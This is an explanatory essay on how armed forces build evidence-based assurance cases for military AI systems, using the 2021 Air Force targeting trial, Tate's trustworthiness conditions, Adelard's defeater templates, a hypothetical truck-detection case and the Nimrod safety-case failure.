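# Assurance of military AI systems: building a case from evidence

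## What it means to assure a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in imagery, speed up operational planning and organise supplies. Assuring such a system means giving the people who decide whether to use it good reasons to believe a stated claim about how it performs a particular task under given conditions. Those reasons rest on evidence that others can inspect, such as development records, test results, trials with operators, experience in combat and legal review. The practice is routine in safety engineering and cybersecurity. Extending it to AI is harder because much of an AI system's behaviour comes from data, and nobody can fully specify that behaviour in advance.

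Armed forces are trying to assure AI systems in a hurry. The US Department of Defense had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress. A strategy the department issued in January 2026 prioritizes speed. Some military AI systems are already used in war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through a platform called the Maven Smart System. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) finds that states are adapting their procurement to acquire military AI faster while trying out different ways to gain assurance that it is lawful, safe and reliable.

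### The 2021 Air Force trial

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the target at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from nearly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this second task, although its confidence was 90 percent.

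Recognition programs commonly attach a confidence score to their outputs. In the changed conditions, about 75 in every 100 identifications were wrong, whereas a user would naturally take a score of 90 percent to mean that about 10 would be.

The figures are one general's rounded, spoken summary. Defense One gave no number of images, no rule for scoring a partly correct answer and no accuracy figure for the favourable conditions, so readers cannot calculate how far accuracy fell. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. Military Times later reported the result as 25 percent accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with data from a second sensor and did not mention field use. The episode is decent evidence that a program can do well in one setting and badly in a similar one with no warning in its own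 scores, but it is poor evidence for any particular error rate.

Simpson blamed unsuitable training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls algorithms "brittle" when they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, and she traces the fault to training data with too many images from one vantage point. A driverless-car company can collect images from other angles, but an air force may have many overhead images and very few others, and pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Simpson did not conclude that the Air Force should give up on using AI to find targets.

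In everyday talk, "trust" covers three things that this trial lets us separate. Confidence is a feeling or a score, such as the program's 90 percent or the belief an officer would have formed after watching only the first round. Trustworthiness is how well the system and its users actually perform, regardless of what anyone believes about them. Justified confidence is confidence no stronger than the available evidence and argument support. After the first round, an observer had some grounds for relying on the program with that sensor at that angle, but none for relying on it from overhead. The second round gave observers a reason to lower their confidence to where it should have been already, even though the program had not become any worse.

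A system can also deserve trust without anyone being able to know that it does. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) compares current machine learning to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. Writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, he expected this ignorance to limit military use of AI more than any lack of capability would. Armed forces would have to either field systems of unknown trustworthiness or hold back systems that might well have been good enough.

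A successful demonstration does little to justify confidence in a military AI system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts justified confidence with technology readiness levels, an older scale of technological maturity on which a successful prototype demonstration could count as progress. Justified confidence requires statistical and empirical evidence across a range of scenarios, and the developers' belief in their product is no substitute. Jennie Hwang, opening the US Army workshop that led to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), noted that "confidence" suggests an intangible feeling. In her view, justified confidence must cover hardware, data, communications and human integration as well as software.

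In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that people can check the machine's work in restricted uses because they still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. That seems right for errors that people can see. Someone looking at a picture can tell that a program has labelled a barn as a missile, but gets no prompt when the program misses a missile.

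### Tate's conditions, and a hypothetical example

A hypothetical tool flags military trucks in drone video. When it draws a box around a vehicle, the analyst watching the video decides whether to report the vehicle. Real systems such as Maven, a US project dating from 2017, do similar work. According to GAO, Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

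Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well. The truck tool finds most of the trucks.
- When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The tool does not mark buses and farm lorries as military vehicles.
- The people who are meant to work with it dependably employ it correctly. The analyst treats a box as a prompt to look closer, and goes on searching the parts of the picture that have no box.

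The condition about users makes trustworthiness a property of people and machine together. Tate includes it because a system can function as designed and still be impossible for people to work with. His example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. He also cites AI tools for reading medical images, which helped doctors find more cancers in controlled experiments. But in clinical practice the tools raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

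A system can also fail because its users ignore it. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, in fighter cockpit tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Relying on a system too much violates the same condition.

Trustworthiness alone does not get a system into service. For Tate, a system counts as assured once the relevant authorities have "sufficient justified confidence" in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Three things then fix the level of assurance: whose trust the decision needs, how much confidence that party requires given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the evidence justifies in that context. In effect the authority compares two quantities, and the system is assured, for that authority and that context, when

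confidence the evidence justifies ≥ confidence the authority requires.

The confidence required and the confidence justified by the evidence can both change while the software stays the same. Suppose the truck tool has done well on 500 clips of desert footage in daylight. That might be ample for an exercise in which a mistake wastes an hour of an analyst's time, but far too little for a headquarters that passes truck sightings to artillery, where the required confidence is higher. If the unit moves to a forest, the justified confidence falls, since desert clips are only weak evidence of how the tool performs among trees. Tate adds that a system must pass several decisions before it enters service, each with its own case to make. Permission to run it on a test range requires different evidence from a safety certificate for the fielded version.

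Tate's definition ties the sufficient level to risks and benefits as the authority perceives them, so it allows a careless authority to call a system assured on evidence that a careful one would reject. In practice, it helps to keep the grounds for the decision open to inspection, so that others can see whether the authority accepted too little evidence.

### Whose confidence, and why designers cannot build it in

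Three stakeholders in the truck tool need to know very different things. The commander needs to know how many trucks the tool will miss or mislabel in the terrain and weather the unit expects, and whether its flags come early enough to act on. The safety regulator needs to know what harm can follow when the tool fails, how likely that harm is, and what will catch the failure before it does harm. The legal adviser needs to know whether the people who act on a flag will still be able to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one and take the precautions the law requires.

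Good evidence for one person may be irrelevant to another. An average detection rate helps the commander but is of little use to the legal adviser, because it doesn't show which vehicles the tool gets wrong.

The stakeholders also include people who are not close to the system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that governs AI in British defence projects, states that officials owe the ministry's leadership and staff, Parliament and the public assurance that defence is adopting AI safely and responsibly. The ministry in turn wants assurance from its commercial suppliers.

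Tate uses a passage from a 2020 policy paper by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz to show how the word "trust" hides these differences. They wrote that testing should build trust with the commander who deploys a system and the operator who delegates tasks to it. Tate reads these as separate needs. The commander requires assurance, while the operator requires an appropriate degree of reliance, which depends on interface design, training and familiarity as well as test results. Congress, meanwhile, wants a justification for the money.

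This is why he objects to "built-in trust", a phrase he finds in the writing of technology executives and researchers. A manufacturer can build durability into a garment or accuracy into a watch because those are properties of the object, but trust depends on who is judging the object. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That passenger list may well persuade a nervous traveller, but a regulator learns nothing from it.

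Tate is just as wary of transparency, which advocates often present as the way to build trust. An explanation that helps an analyst decide whether to believe a flag will usually not satisfy a regulator. He therefore treats explanations as components of an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim. They are worth including when they improve an operator's reliance on the system or strengthen a stakeholder's confidence in a particular claim.

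This disagreement is partly about wording. Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger, whom he criticises for a section titled "Building Trust In", had made clear that they meant building systems that deserve trust, which designers help to do. He also thinks engineers must work out at the design stage how people and machine will cooperate, because later changes to training or interfaces generally cannot fix a bad concept. The remaining disagreement is about whether design is enough to produce the right degree of trust. No known design method can get commanders, operators and the public to trust a system to the right degree before any of them has seen evidence or used it, and finding a way of working that suits them will often take trial and error.

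In *Trust in AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, Balis and O'Neill (2022) reach a compatible view by studying command. They argue that good data and interpretable models are not enough to secure trust, and that armed forces must also change their organisation, training and command structures.

### Assurance, guarantee and insurance

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short guide published in 2021 by the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), takes a more practical approach. It describes assurance as providing "a compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system or the algorithm." The guide distinguishes assurance from both guarantees and insurance. Unlike a guarantee, for which the guide uses the non-word "ensurance", assurance does not promise safety or anything else. It gives people confidence that a bad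 event is unlikely, while insurance protects them, often financially, against the effects if one happens.

An army's truck tool can fail even after the army has assured it, and the failure would not by itself show that the assurance was bad. To judge the assurance fairly, reviewers would need to check whether the evidence supported the confidence people placed in the tool at the time.

Dstl says a compelling case includes evidence against the system. Assessors should try to make the system misbehave, and if they find no negative evidence they "probably haven't looked hard enough". This is a useful check on any file that contains only successes, which is what Simpson's testers would have had if they had stopped after the first sensor.

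The amount of evidence needed depends on risk and exposure. Dstl defines risk as the likelihood of a failure combined with the severity of its consequences. Exposure grows with the number of systems in use and the time for which people use them. Suppose, for illustration, that a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 operating hours. Three copies running for 100 hours each accumulate 300 hours and an expected 0.03 dangerous failures. A thousand copies running for 1,000 hours each accumulate a million hours and an expected 100 dangerous failures. An authority that accepted the risk of the small trial would want evidence of a far lower failure rate before it approved the large fleet. Dstl's own example of a system that needs very strong evidence is the transatlantic airliner.

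Gathering more evidence takes more money and time, and an armed force that waits too long can miss the benefit of a system. If it uses the system too early, the system may still be unsafe. Dstl offers no formula for the right amount of evidence and calls the matter "as yet, an unanswered question". Older kinds of engineering can rely on recognised good practice, but Dstl's guide said that people had to argue each case separately for AI.

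### Where the technical evidence comes from

Much of it comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation, which practitioners shorten to TEVV. Dstl gives each word a distinct meaning, which the truck tool can illustrate:

| Activity | Dstl's meaning | Truck tool |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Checks one specific function against pass/fail criteria | Does a box appear around the truck in this clip within two seconds? |
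| Evaluation | Combines several tests and experimental use into an overall judgement | After a month of tests and trial shifts, is the tool good enough for a brigade exercise? |
| Verification | Checks the system against its specification | The specification demands 90 trucks found out of 100 in daylight footage. Does the tool find them? |
| Validation | Checks the system against the user's need | The analysts work mostly at night. Does the tool help them? |

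The tool in the last two rows could pass verification but fail validation, and its supplier could still truthfully report that it had met every requirement in the contract.

Definitions of testing and evaluation vary. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines testing as generating data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation as judging those data against stated criteria. Under these definitions, a test needs no pass mark. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, treats test and evaluation as a single discipline of collecting and analysing evidence, and calls for it to continue throughout a system's life instead of serving as a gate before acceptance.

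Verification is hard to apply to AI because no one can write a complete specification of, for example, what a truck looks like from the air. Developers instead supply thousands of labelled pictures, which Dstl observes partly express the requirement. A gap in the pictures is therefore a gap in the specification, which is a reasonable way to interpret the Air Force failure. Testers also have very little experience with AI to draw on, whereas engineers have about 80 years of experience with radar. Heather Frase, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the workshop recorded by the National Academies that efficient test design depends on knowing how earlier systems behaved.

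Dstl also distinguishes process evidence, which concerns how developers made the system, from product evidence, which comes from examining or running the finished system. For the truck tool, process evidence might be a record showing that three people labelled each training image independently and how often they disagreed. Product evidence might be a count of the tool's errors on footage that its developers have never seen. An assurance case generally needs both, because a careful process can still produce a poor tool, and a product test gives high-quality information about only the conditions and period it covers. Dstl considers a supplier's track record and professional accreditation useful, but only to a limited extent.

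The Air Force trial suggests how the two kinds of evidence work together. An accurate record of the training data would have shown that the program was trained on few or no overhead views and might do poorly on them. Only running the program could show that its accuracy would fall as low as 25 percent while its confidence scores stayed high.

### Technical findings and outside demands

All of this belongs to internal assurance, the technical work on whether a system behaves as someone claims, such as measuring how many trucks the tool misses at dusk. External considerations are the operational, legal, ethical and public demands on the system, and they determine which claims matter and how strong the support for each must be. If a legal adviser insists on separate evidence that the tool does not mistake ambulances for military trucks, that demand is external, although the engineer must go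 back to the test footage and check for this error to meet it.

The decision to field a system lies mostly on the external side. Richard and colleagues separate it from both testing and evaluation. In their account, the decision-maker, who is typically outside the test organisation, weighs the evaluators' judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule, and can therefore reach a defensible decision that the test results alone would not have predicted. A headquarters short of analysts might accept a truck-detection tool that misses one truck in five, because people working without it would miss more. It might turn down a more accurate tool that it cannot afford, or one whose few errors involve ambulances.

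External demands rarely rule out a whole type of system. Under its 2024 directive, the UK Ministry of Defence keeps no list of acceptable and unacceptable AI applications. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system does its task, and that choices at any point in the system's life can make the same concept succeed or fail. Approving "truck recognition" in general would therefore mean little. Officials have to judge a particular tool, with its own data, screen, users and orders, and they need engineers to supply most of the facts for that judgement.

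Engineers have traditionally left safety, security, ethics and performance to separate groups of specialists. Tate considers that reasonable for toasters and telephones but unworkable for sophisticated autonomous systems, where one design choice affects all four. If the truck tool's developers lower the threshold for drawing a box, the tool will miss fewer trucks, as the commander wants, but it will probably also flag more civilian lorries. The legal adviser will need to know that before anyone relies on the new setting.

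## How claims, arguments and evidence form a case

An assurance case sets out the reasons for relying on a system so that a commander, a regulator and a lawyer can all inspect them. It has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and an argument in between that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A test report can leave the argument out. Testers might record that the truck tool found 92 of every 100 trucks in 500 desert clips. That result supports using the tool on next month's exercise only if the exercise area looks like that desert, the drones carry the same camera and the analysts act on the boxes. Whoever writes the case has to state these conditions and give grounds for each.

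Safety cases developed in Britain because detailed rules could not keep up with new technology. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, traces them to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set a goal of safety without prescribing the means, and to the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people offshore. Offshore operators must now submit a case showing that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to people as far as is reasonably practicable. Buyers of military AI face a similar problem because they have no settled rules to check a product against.

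### What the standards ask for

The international standard for assurance cases is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. Stroud quotes its definition of an assurance case as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence and in a given context. "Sound" is used here in its logical sense. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

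The inference "the tool found 92 percent of trucks in the desert clips, so it will find about 92 percent on exercise" is invalid, which a reader can see from the written argument alone. Adding the premise that the clips represent the exercise area makes it roughly valid, but someone then has to check whether that premise is true, which takes engineers, footage and usually money.

An assurance case can follow the standard and still be weak. An earlier edition of the part on assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, specified what a case must contain and how it must be structured, but expressly set no requirements on the quality of the contents.

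British defence policy ties each case to a particular use and environment. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a contractor must argue that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The ministry's current equipment safety policy, *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), tells officials to consider separate cases for different applications, and to update the risk assessment when a unit plans to use equipment outside the parameters of the approved case. It also recommends, but does not require, that users review a case at least every two years. The policy calls for an update whenever the equipment or its use changes materially, which matters because two years is a long time for software that a supplier may retrain every month.

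### Breaking a claim down

"The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute. In a report that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe five kinds of step, called blocks, for getting from such a claim to something testable. The blocks come from a study of real safety cases. Each step needs a side claim to justify the move from one level to the next. The truck examples here are hypothetical.

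| Block | What it does | Truck tool | What the side claim must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a claim more precise | "Finds trucks well" becomes "boxes at least 90 of every 100 trucks" | Ninety is enough for the task |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Separate claims for open ground, villages and tree cover | The drones will film no other kind of ground |
| Substitution | Swaps the subject for an equivalent one | A claim about the fielded version becomes one about the tested version | Both versions behave alike on the unit's computers |
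| Calculation or proof | Works out a value | Trucks missed per day, from the miss rate and expected traffic | The traffic estimate and the formula are right |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim to evidence | A count of boxed trucks in test footage | The count measures what the claim is about |

Many of the weak points of an AI case are likely to be in the last column. Testers may carefully measure detection on a version of the tool that the supplier then compresses to run on a field laptop. If compression changed the tool's behaviour, the measurement will not show how well the compressed version detects. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they often leave side claims out of their outlines to keep them short, and warn that a real case would have to detail and justify those claims.

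Engineers usually draw these structures as diagrams. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, call Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) the most used graphical notation. A GSN diagram is a tree in which rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it, and circles at the bottom hold evidence. Black-headed arrows connect each element to whatever supports it, and white-headed arrows attach context, such as the type of drone. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. For the truck tool, the top rectangle might lead to a parallelogram marked "argue over each type of terrain", then to a rectangle for each terrain, then to circles for the test results.

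The other common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has the same three parts with plainer names. Adelard's blocks extend CAE by limiting writers to a small set of argument steps, each with its own side claim. The choice of notation matters less than whether the writers explain their reasoning, because both GSN and CAE let them draw an arrow from a test result to a claim without saying why the result supports it.

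### A framework for the US Defense Department

Before anyone draws a diagram, the organisation has to decide who will write the case, who will accept it and when. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a process for the US Defense Department, where several of them work in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

They start from the complaint that specialists work separately. A penetration-testing team looks for familiar software weaknesses and may never ask whether slightly altered input data could cause an AI model to make a serious mistake. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but does not realise that a malicious sensor feed could make the robot move dangerously. Each group approves its part, and nobody sees the vulnerability. The groups also misunderstand each other because safety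 engineers speak of hazards and mishaps, cyber specialists speak of threats and exploits, and legal offices may use neither vocabulary.

Their remedy is to give every system the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope and throughout its life, it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". Safety, security, legal and performance findings then all support parts of that claim. The definition of "harm" is broad enough to allow this because it covers undesirable effects on people, property, the environment, society or the mission itself.

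The process has three phases:

- **Prepare.** The developers describe the mission need, the system, its AI components and its foreseeable misuse. They divide the top-level claim into sub-claims, and settle what evidence each will need and how reviewers will accept the case.
- **Establish.** They plan an assessment, carry it out, analyse the results, make improvements and check that the improvements worked. They repeat this until the stakeholders accept the case. An assessment can be a test, a survey, an audit or a simulation.
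- **Maintain.** After fielding, they monitor performance and changes in the data, control new versions, investigate incidents and reassess the system at regular intervals and after major changes.

Setting the evidence requirements before testing is probably the most valuable feature, because it makes it harder to narrow a claim afterwards to fit the results. The loop in the second phase is risky because a team that adjusts a model and retests it on the same footage until it passes will end up with a model suited to that footage.

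The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as grounds for "justified" confidence, whereas Kapusta and colleagues ask for "sufficient" confidence. They call a system assured once the relevant stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the case. As with Tate's definition, a system could therefore count as assured because its stakeholders are easily satisfied. The main protection against this is that stakeholders must be able to see how the developers justify each claim. Kapusta and colleagues' framework sets no thresholds for performance or risk and prescribes no methods or roles. They describe no system that has been through the process, and they acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before applying it.

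### An Adelard template and its defeaters

Adelard's report for Dstl gives some of that detail for autonomous systems, with argument templates for safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor built with machine learning, and later changes to the system. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted users to adapt the templates rather than fill in blanks.

The requirements template replaces the claim that a component has some property, such as detecting trucks reliably, with the claim that it meets a list of requirements. This deals with the problem that nobody can fully specify what a truck looks like, and the new claim is much easier to test. The side claim is that meeting the requirements amounts to having the property. To support it, the author must show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

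Each of these can fail for the truck tool. The requirements are not well-defined if one labeller counts a burnt-out truck as a truck and another does not. They are incomplete if they leave out rain, and invalid if they specify daylight but the analysts work at night. In all three cases, the tool could meet every listed requirement and still detect trucks unreliably.

Bloomfield and colleagues call objections like these defeaters, a term they borrow from informal logic, and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as footage in which the tool misses half the trucks. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it to be false. For example, if the developers trained the tool on some of the test clips, its score on those clips no longer shows that the tool is excellent, even though it may be.

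Authors add the defeaters to the case and answer them with further claims and evidence, so the case grows as reviewers raise objections. They can find defeaters by looking for untreated hazards, signs of personal bias or gaps in test coverage, and by building a counter-case to try to refute the claim. Adelard held two workshops for this purpose, with officials from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and experts from the United States and Germany.

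Machine learning creates a defeater that better documentation cannot remove. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace a requirement to the code that implements it. The Ministry of Defence's 2023 standard states that this may be impossible with machine learning, and requires contractors to offer alternative arguments that they have met the requirement. Adelard's sensor template instead relies on real and simulated trials, and on the development process, including its verification and validation.

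### The truck tool's case

A case for the commander of a brigade that wants the tool for an exercise might look like this. All the details are invented.

- **Top claim:** On next month's exercise, in daylight over the training area, analysts using version 3 of the tool will report at least 90 of every 100 trucks that the drones film, and no more than one report in ten will be wrong.
  - **Sub-claim 1: These figures and conditions match what the commander needs.**
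    - Evidence: a signed record in which the commander and the analysts agree the error rates, the hours and the area.
    - Defeater: the duty roster has the analysts doing most of their work after dark.
  - **Sub-claim 2: The tool boxes at least 90 of every 100 trucks in the test footage.**
    - Evidence: a count on footage that the developers have never seen, labelled by people outside the company.
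    - Defeater: some of the clips come from flights that also supplied training data.
  - **Sub-claim 3: The test footage resembles what the drones will film.**
    - Evidence: a comparison with recent flights over the training area, by height, camera angle, light and type of vehicle.
    - Defeater: the test drones filmed at a slant, and the exercise plan has them flying directly overhead.
  - **Sub-claim 4: The analysts find at least as many unboxed trucks as they wrongly dismiss boxed ones, and reject enough false boxes to keep nine reports in ten correct.**
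    - Evidence: trial shifts on footage in which the organisers know where every truck is.
    - Defeater: the analysts knew that observers were counting, and searched harder than usual.
  - **Sub-claim 5: The tool and its conditions of use will stay as tested, or a named officer will notice the change and suspend its use.**
    - Evidence: version records, a daily check on a sample of footage, and an order giving the officer that power.
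    - Defeater: the supplier can update the model remotely without telling the unit.

If sub-claim 4 holds, the analysts report at least as many of the trucks as the tool boxes. For example, if the tool boxes 90 of 100 trucks and the analysts wrongly dismiss three of those, they must find at least three of the ten unboxed trucks to get back to 90. Without that sub-claim, an excellent result for the tool would establish nothing about the reports that reach the commander. Including it makes the case cover the user as well as the software, as Tate's definition of trustworthiness requires.

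The brigade can deal with a defeater in several ways. It could answer the objection about camera angle by filming from overhead and testing the tool again. If it has no time for that, it can narrow the top claim to slanted views and bar the drones from flying overhead while analysts rely on the tool. The commander then gets a narrower claim with better support. The brigade could also leave the objection unanswered and openly accept the risk, so that the commander at least knows what the risk is.

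Small doubts add up across a case. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the five sub-claims, and the top claim needs all of them. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 75 percent, because the doubts might never overlap. The side claims add further doubt. Few people could defend a figure like 95 percent for most of these sub-claims. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic. In many situations, they expect assessors to work on each defeater until they judge it insignificant, and then to express confidence in words such as "adequate".

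### The same tool for the legal adviser

The top claim changes when the reader is the legal adviser to a headquarters that passes truck sightings to artillery. The claim might then be that the people who act on a flag can tell a military truck from a civilian vehicle and have the time and information to take the precautions the law requires.

The detection rate, on which the commander's case depended, matters less to the adviser, who needs the tool's errors broken down by type of vehicle. Suppose the test footage contains 1,000 civilian vehicles, ten of them ambulances, and the tool flags 20 of the 1,000 as military trucks. The commander might accept this false-flag rate of 2 percent. But if eight of the 20 are ambulances, the tool has wrongly flagged 80 percent of the ambulances in the footage.

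The sub-claim about analysts also needs different evidence, from trials in which analysts and headquarters staff must reject wrong flags under time pressure. The case must add a sub-claim that the staff who receive a sighting know whether a person has checked it. The sub-claims about representative footage and version control still apply, but representative footage must now include enough ambulances and buses, which desert flights may not provide.

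Kapusta and colleagues would put both sets of sub-claims under their single top-level claim, with the commander's under "intended outcomes" and the legal adviser's under "unacceptable risks". This helps when the developers lower the tool's threshold to catch more trucks, because the same authors have to revise both branches and will see the effect on ambulances.

### The Nimrod safety case

A case can have every part in place and still be worthless. The Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and reported its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In passages quoted by *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded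 that one prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case was produced. The ministry outsourced it to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, took part, and very few people there knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The case left 40 percent of the risks open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

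The executive summary of the Nimrod review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says that work on the aircraft's safety case became a box-ticking exercise because of an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". People who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to investigate an unresolved hazard.

Haddon-Cave's claim that a better case would have saved XV230 is counterfactual but well founded. Competent engineers who looked could have found that fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees, that the bay had no fire suppression, and that the fleet had a history of leaks going back to the 1970s. The fault in the Air Force's target-recognition program would have been harder to find that way, because the program's own confidence scores did not reveal it.

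He found similar faults across military safety cases. Authors gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but did not assess the quality of the argument. A witness at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made much the same complaint about railway safety cases, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". Haddon-Cave was also wary of GSN diagrams, having seen some that were yards long. He warned that starting from the goal of showing that a system is safe invites authors to work backwards from that conclusion.

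He wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. But he wanted the ministry to write them in-house, with front-line operators and maintainers playing a major part, and to rename them "Risk Cases" because their purpose is to manage risk. British defence has followed this advice in part. The 2023 standard still calls them safety cases and has contractors produce them. Under the 2026 policy, either the official responsible for the equipment or the equipment's user owns the case, operators must understand it, and someone independent must assure it.

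### Ways to stop a case assuming its conclusion

Dstl advises assessors to look for failures, and the Ministry of Defence's standard requires something similar of contractors. They must do engineering work that is "capable of detecting counter-evidence", meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. When an autonomous system does something unexpected, they must analyse whether the behaviour is part of the design or evidence against it. They must also supply diverse evidence, so that one faulty test cannot invalidate the whole argument.

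The phrase "capable of detecting" matters because a test that almost any tool would pass provides almost no evidence. Suppose a good truck-detection tool passes a fair-weather demonstration 95 times in 100 and a poor one passes it 80 times in 100. An observer who initially thought the tool was equally likely to be good or poor should be only about 54 percent confident that it is good after a pass. Suppose a harder test uses dusk light and camouflage nets, and a good tool passes it 70 times in 100 while a poor one passes only 10. A pass on this test should raise the observer's confidence to about 88 percent. The second test is far more informative, though the supplier of a good tool runs a greater risk of failing it.

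Writing defeaters down ties each doubt to a particular claim and keeps a record of it. The weakness is that the team making the case chooses which defeaters to include. A team already convinced that its aircraft was safe could have listed a dozen easy objections and answered them all.

Independent review is meant to deal with this. The standard provides for a safety auditor from a separate organisation, acting for the ministry, to check whether safety work is valid and fit for purpose as well as whether it followed the plan. British nuclear practice goes further. According to Stroud, the justification for complex technology there has two parts. The first shows that the manufacturer followed good practice, and the second contains checks made independently of the manufacturer. The same technique can't count towards both. For the truck tool, the supplier's own test results could not also serve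 as the independent check, however good they were. Independent reviewers also need skill, which the railway auditors at Ladbroke Grove may have lacked.

The most ambitious reply is Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, lead author of Adelard's templates, developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Its aim, in Stroud's summary, is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt or new evidence could change the decision. Arguments should be deductive, so that if the sub-claims and side claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Defeaters can have supporting cases of their own. The method also scrutinises evidence using confirmation measures, which compare how well the evidence fits the claim being true with how well it fits the claim being false, much as in the comparison of the two truck tests.

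A deductive argument moves uncertainty into the premises, where reviewers can find it. "The test footage resembles what the drones will film" becomes a premise that someone must defend, when it might otherwise have been an unspoken assumption. Indefeasible confidence looks much harder to reach for a military system, because an enemy can produce new evidence on purpose, for example by painting trucks to look like buses. At best, a case could justify it for a claim limited to a short period and to tactics already seen.

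### Templates and automated reviewers

Researchers have recently tried to make cases quicker to write and check. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer reusable templates aimed mainly at generative AI and AI agents. They argue that older safety cases relied on precise specifications and stable designs, whereas developers learn what these AI systems can do only after training them. Someone else may also own the underlying model and change it without notice, as in the defeater to sub-claim 5.

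Lee and colleagues classify claims, arguments and evidence by type and combine them into patterns for recurring problems. One pattern, for situations with no agreed right answer to test against, is to argue that the system is no worse than whatever people use now. A brigade could adopt this for the truck tool by claiming that analysts with the tool miss no more trucks than analysts without it. This comparison is easier to test than an absolute standard, but if analysts perform poorly without the tool, matching them would not show that the tool is good enough for artillery. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, where errors have very different consequences from those of a targeting system.

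Templates could also bring back the Nimrod problem by making it easy to produce a document that looks complete. Reviewers already struggle with the volume of material. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers who have to read through so much material may comment on the presentation and not the argument.

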